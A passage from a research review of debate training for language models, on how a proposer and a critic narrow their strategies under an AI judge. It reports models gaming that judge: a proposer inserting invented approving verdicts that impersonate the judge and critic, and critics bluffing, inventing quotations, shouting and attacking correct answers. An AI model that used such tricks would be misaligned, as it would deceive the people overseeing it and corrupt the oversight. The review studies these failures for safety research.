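Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. If the judge accepts 70 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.73. If the proposer learns to mislead the judge into accepting 20 wrong answers along with 73 correct ones, the coefficient drops to 0.29. In the runs without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily, while in debate it stayed stable for much longer.

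The coefficient is an overall score, so it can stay stable even if the critic loses its refutation for one uncommon kind of error.

Lost refutations seem to have done limited harm to accuracy in these runs. At its peak accuracy, the model trained by debate got 25.3% of new problems wrong, compared with 22.7% for the baseline, which was trained on the answer key and so had no judge to fool. Most of the errors therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the problems. Unrefuted families of wrong answers could account for the remaining 2.6 points, but so could other differences in training, since debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the proposer.

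Lying may also have been harder than telling the truth on these problems. When Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to give wrong answers, it started with much lower accuracy but learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic. They suggest solving a problem was the easier way to win. That may not hold for questions where a convincing lie is easier to find than the truth.

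### One trick in nine out of ten outputs

Training without a critic produced the clearest case of one strategy taking over. The proposer began adding comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or a critic and called the reasoning sound. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial.

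One of these solutions is to a problem in which a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile, one at a time and in order, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It then made up approving verdicts from the critic and the judge, and the real judge accepted the answer.

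The answer is wrong because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive partway through the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the total is 704. A critic could have explained this in one or two sentences.

The 90% figure shows how quickly a habit can spread if it works on every question. It does not measure the variety of the mathematics, since a model could solve problems in many ways and add the same imaginary verdict to each solution. Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the problems, and found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning correct mathematics. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

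Each refutation also applies only to some answers, so a critic has fewer chances to practise it than to practise a confident tone, which it can use in every debate. For example, it can practise checking whether a minimum is attainable only on answers that propose one. Suppose a bluff wins 30% of all debates, and a refutation wins 90% of the 5% of debates in which it applies. A critic that always bluffs gets an average reward of 0.30. Using the refutation wherever it applies would raise this only to 0.33, so training does little to preserve the refutation.

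Adding a critic stopped the proposer from impersonating the judge, its most common trick, by late in debate training. The proposer still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### The critic's two main strategies

In debate training, the critic settled on two main strategies. One was to point out the proposer's skipped steps or unjustified claims, and the judge found this convincing. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether numbers should be real or complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

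The first strategy covers errors as different as an algebra slip and an unattainable minimum, so its description does not show whether the critic stopped using any particular refutation. The standard prompt also asked for only the single most important error, so each debate shows at most one of the objections the critic may have considered in private.

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues tried prompting it to confirm correct solutions and, separately, to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both prompts led to the same behaviour.

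The critic's reward probably explains why. By this stage about three quarters of the proposer's answers were correct, and on those the critic can win votes only if the judge makes a mistake. A concession that persuades the judge earns nothing, while a quibble that wins one of eight votes earns 0.125. As the proposer improves, a growing share of the critic's training debates can reward only unjustified attacks.

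Kenton and colleagues kept this under control by limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues write that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit. Even with limits, the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the answer, while also pointing out real mistakes.

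They worry that a word limit could also prevent the critic from explaining subtle flaws. Under a 150-word limit, the critic can't give a refutation that takes 200 words, however widely it explores. A long training run could then make that refutation rare, because the critic could never win with it.

To test whether extra debate turns help more when the judge is weaker, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes.

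Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it was with the standard judge. But its replies also used capital letters and accusations. The extra turn did not help with the standard judge.

A narrow critic would matter less if the critic didn't need training, but the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic worked no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment found little overall benefit from improving the critic, but it selected the best of several critiques as a stand-in for training that takes less compute.

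### Matches between neighbouring checkpoints

Both debaters can change while their win rates stay level. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched debaters from different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Each debater played opponents from the same checkpoint and from checkpoints 5% of training earlier and later. Against a given critic, later proposers did better than earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training. Against a given proposer, later critics did better until about 25%. After those points, neither role improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles.

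These matches can show that neighbouring checkpoints play about equally well, but not that the debaters have run out of useful arguments. Sort the proposer's answers into kinds. Let aᵢ(f) be the share of kind f among the answers of proposer i, and let cⱼ(f) be the chance that critic j defeats an answer of that kind. The proposer's win rate is then

W(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(f) × (1 − cⱼ(f))

where the sum runs over all kinds of answer. If no proposer in the comparison tells a certain lie, its share is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum no matter how badly the critics would handle it. If the proposers do tell the lie but no critic tries the refutation, c is zero for every critic, and replacing one critic with another changes nothing.

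Suppose the critic at 10% of training refutes a certain lie half the time, but by 60% it almost never tries to. The proposer at 65% tells this lie in 40% of its answers, and the lie almost always wins against critics from 60%, 65% and 70%. The proposer's win rate would be 20 points lower against the critic from 10%, but no match pairs checkpoints that far apart.

Slow cycles can escape detection for the same reason. A proposer could return to an old lie long after the critic had forgotten how to refute it, and every match between neighbouring checkpoints would still look even. Matches between distant checkpoints would reveal a forgotten refutation, but they would miss a refutation that no checkpoint ever produced. The results are therefore consistent with a local equilibrium, which is weaker than the global equilibrium that a safety case requires.

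### A critic that attacked everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic's output narrowed much more visibly. Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play both roles on competition mathematics. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in some runs and the original Qwen3 model in others.

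The critic came to attack every proposal in the same harsh terms, whether or not the proposal contained a mistake. As a result, the judges rejected more and more correct answers, although the stronger judge did so more gradually. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first, then condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Proposals still became more accurate. This is possible because training compares different proposals for the same question. If the judge accepts 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, the correct ones receive a higher reward on average, so training favours them even though the judge rejects most of them.

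The outlook is worse for the critic. If its usual attack already defeats 95% of wrong answers, genuine refutations can raise that rate by at most five percentage points, so training gives the critic little extra reward for finding what is wrong with an answer. The critic may also lose the ability to do so, and the proposer's accuracy would not show this until some wrong answers began to survive the usual attack.

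The results come from a single random seed, and they may exaggerate how narrow a more capable debater would become. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason. The limit leaves the critic less room to compare objections in private before choosing one.

### When the players barely learned

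In papers on debate, "collapse" does not always mean a loss of entropy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to play prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which sub-claim to examine next, ideally one that the estimator has badly misjudged. A larger language model checks the final sub-claim.

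The claims concerned answers to reading-comprehension questions. The estimator learned from the larger model's labels, with a penalty of (y − p)² for giving probability p to a sub-claim with label y (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, and was updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a run of 100 iterations.

According to the abstract, the players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or collapsed into uninformative equilibria. The results section instead describes a prover that learned very little. Its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, its average reward was mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear improvement. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed no sustained progress.

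This was not entropy collapse, because a model that barely changes during training keeps most of its original variety. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient training can learn. A simpler explanation is that the models were too weak for the task. In their sample debate, the sub-claims did not follow from the claim above them, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout. The reward therefore carried little information about which moves were good.

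A negative result from legal reasoning also provides little evidence about narrowing. Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, trained a student model to write legal arguments and rewarded it for arguments that survived an attack by a recent copy of itself. A control model had similar training without the opponent. A judge that did not know which model wrote each argument preferred the self-play model 28 times and the control 29 times, with nine ties. After Kim strengthened the opponent, each model won 32 times.

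These samples are small. With 57 decided comparisons, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 62%. Earlier, Kim had found an apparent advantage of 29% on 18 cases, which disappeared when the test grew to 29 cases.

The reward was also flawed because it depended on whether the student and the opponent cited the same authorities as a reference answer. A strong opponent cites law that supports the other side, so its rebuttals had almost no effect on the score. The student therefore had little reason to adapt its arguments to the opponent, and the experiment can't show how a more effective opponent would have affected the variety of the student's arguments.

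### What nobody measured

None of the studies of these runs reports entropy, strategy diversity or detection by type of error, whereas the attacker studies measured the variety of attacks. The debate studies track rewards, accuracy and the judge's verdicts, and most of their evidence about strategies comes from reading transcripts. It is therefore unknown whether a debate critic lost entropy during training or stopped using a refutation it had once used.

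There are a few partial measurements. Kenton and colleagues report how often impersonation occurred, but only in training without a critic. Arnesen and colleagues found that when a model argued without an opponent, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Brown and colleagues come closest to measuring detection by type of error. They tracked lie detection by topic and found that a critic recovered slowly from a deliberately created blind spot, especially under weaker judges.

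Self-play studies outside debate show that the missing entropy measurements would be easy to collect. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a single model both sets reasoning problems and solves them. Its entropy fell during training and, when logged separately for each role, was always higher for setting problems. When the researchers stopped training the problem-setting role, overall entropy fell more slowly, probably because the model received fewer updates. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained also share one set of weights, so updates for either role could reduce the entropy of both.

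Low entropy in one player can also leave the other with nothing to learn from. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a game in which one model invents problems and another solves them. When its entropy collapsed, the solver solved most problems either every time or never. The inventor earned no reward for either kind, so its training signal disappeared. The solver's entropy stayed stable when it was trained with a different algorithm.

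A debate critic similarly depends on variety in its opponent's solutions. If the proposer gives nearly the same solution to a question every time, the critic can practise on only one kind of flaw for that question. No published debate run shows whether this happens.

### Lost exploration or the judge's taste

A critic's arguments can become less diverse because it stops trying certain refutations or because the judge prefers a certain style. In the first case, the judge would reward the refutation, but its probability is so low that the critic never writes it. In the second, the critic does write the refutation, but the refutation's advantage is zero or negative because a bluff or a harsh tone wins at least as often.

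Most observations of trained debaters fit better with an explanation based on the judge's preferences. The clearest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge. They kept the starting model and the task the same, but the critic relied mainly on bluffs instead of pointing out real gaps in reasoning and quibbling over wording. Critiques also grew longer when there was no word limit, which fits this explanation because the judge favoured long ones. The uniform attacks in Wells and colleagues' experiment fit too, since they won even against correct answers.

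Impersonation also fits, although it arose in the proposer. The proposer easily learned the trick during training and came to use it in nearly every output. With more exploration, it would probably have learned the trick sooner.

Optimizing arguments for a judge can make them less diverse even without reinforcement learning. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves instructions for debaters within fixed categories of strategy. Eight sample instructions from the manipulation category all tell the debater to present itself as an authority, and most of them begin with almost the same words. Their Elo ratings, which estimate strength from match results, run from 566 to 663. On the usual scale, the highest-rated would beat the lowest-rated about 64% of the time. Some of that gap may be noise, but it suggests that selection favored some phrasings of a single idea over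 others.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics in a way that helps separate the two causes. They froze the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could therefore learn to recognize many errors that it struggled to prove to the judge.

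This points to the judge as the obstacle, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that it may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its verdict. But lost exploration could also explain the result. Recognizing that an answer is wrong is easier than explaining why, and there may have been persuasive explanations that the critic almost never sampled. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the judge would have accepted a good refutation from another source.

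Other observations fit both causes. The critic's reward levelled off early in debate training, which could mean that the judge would not reward better arguments or that the critic had stopped finding them. Under the weakened judge, the critic's valid objections may have been mostly about copying mistakes because a judge with no private reasoning can check little else, or because the critic stopped looking for deeper flaws once bluffing worked.

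A biased judge can also reduce exploration. If bluffs win more often than a valid refutation, training makes the refutation rarer. If a developer later switches to a better judge, the critic may no longer write the refutation often enough for that judge to reward it. It is therefore safer to correct the judge's bias early in training.

The results of debate training may depend heavily on whether the judge checks the debaters' claims. In tests without training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony. Three of the five pairs of models met both conditions. In the other two, the judge became much less likely to verify claims once a critic joined the debate. If a judge like that set the rewards in training,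 a confident false claim could receive as much reward as a correct refutation.

Using several different judges might help, because a style that fools one may not fool the others. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) proposes such protocols and notes that researchers have rarely tested them. But adding judges would not help when the critic never writes the refutation in the first place.

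On some tasks, a developer can replace the judge's opinion with an external check. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one fact in a biography that it predicts is wrong, or one test that it predicts a program will fail, and the check determines whether the critic is right. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies in which 88.9% of the facts were correct. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many checks. Critics that kept learning also worked better than fixed ones.

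Capital letters and bluffs earn no reward in this game, so the judge's preferences cannot explain any narrowing in the range of errors the critic proposes. But the critic proposes only four possible errors per biography during training. If it never proposes a certain type of error, the external check cannot confirm it, and the generator is not trained to stop making it.
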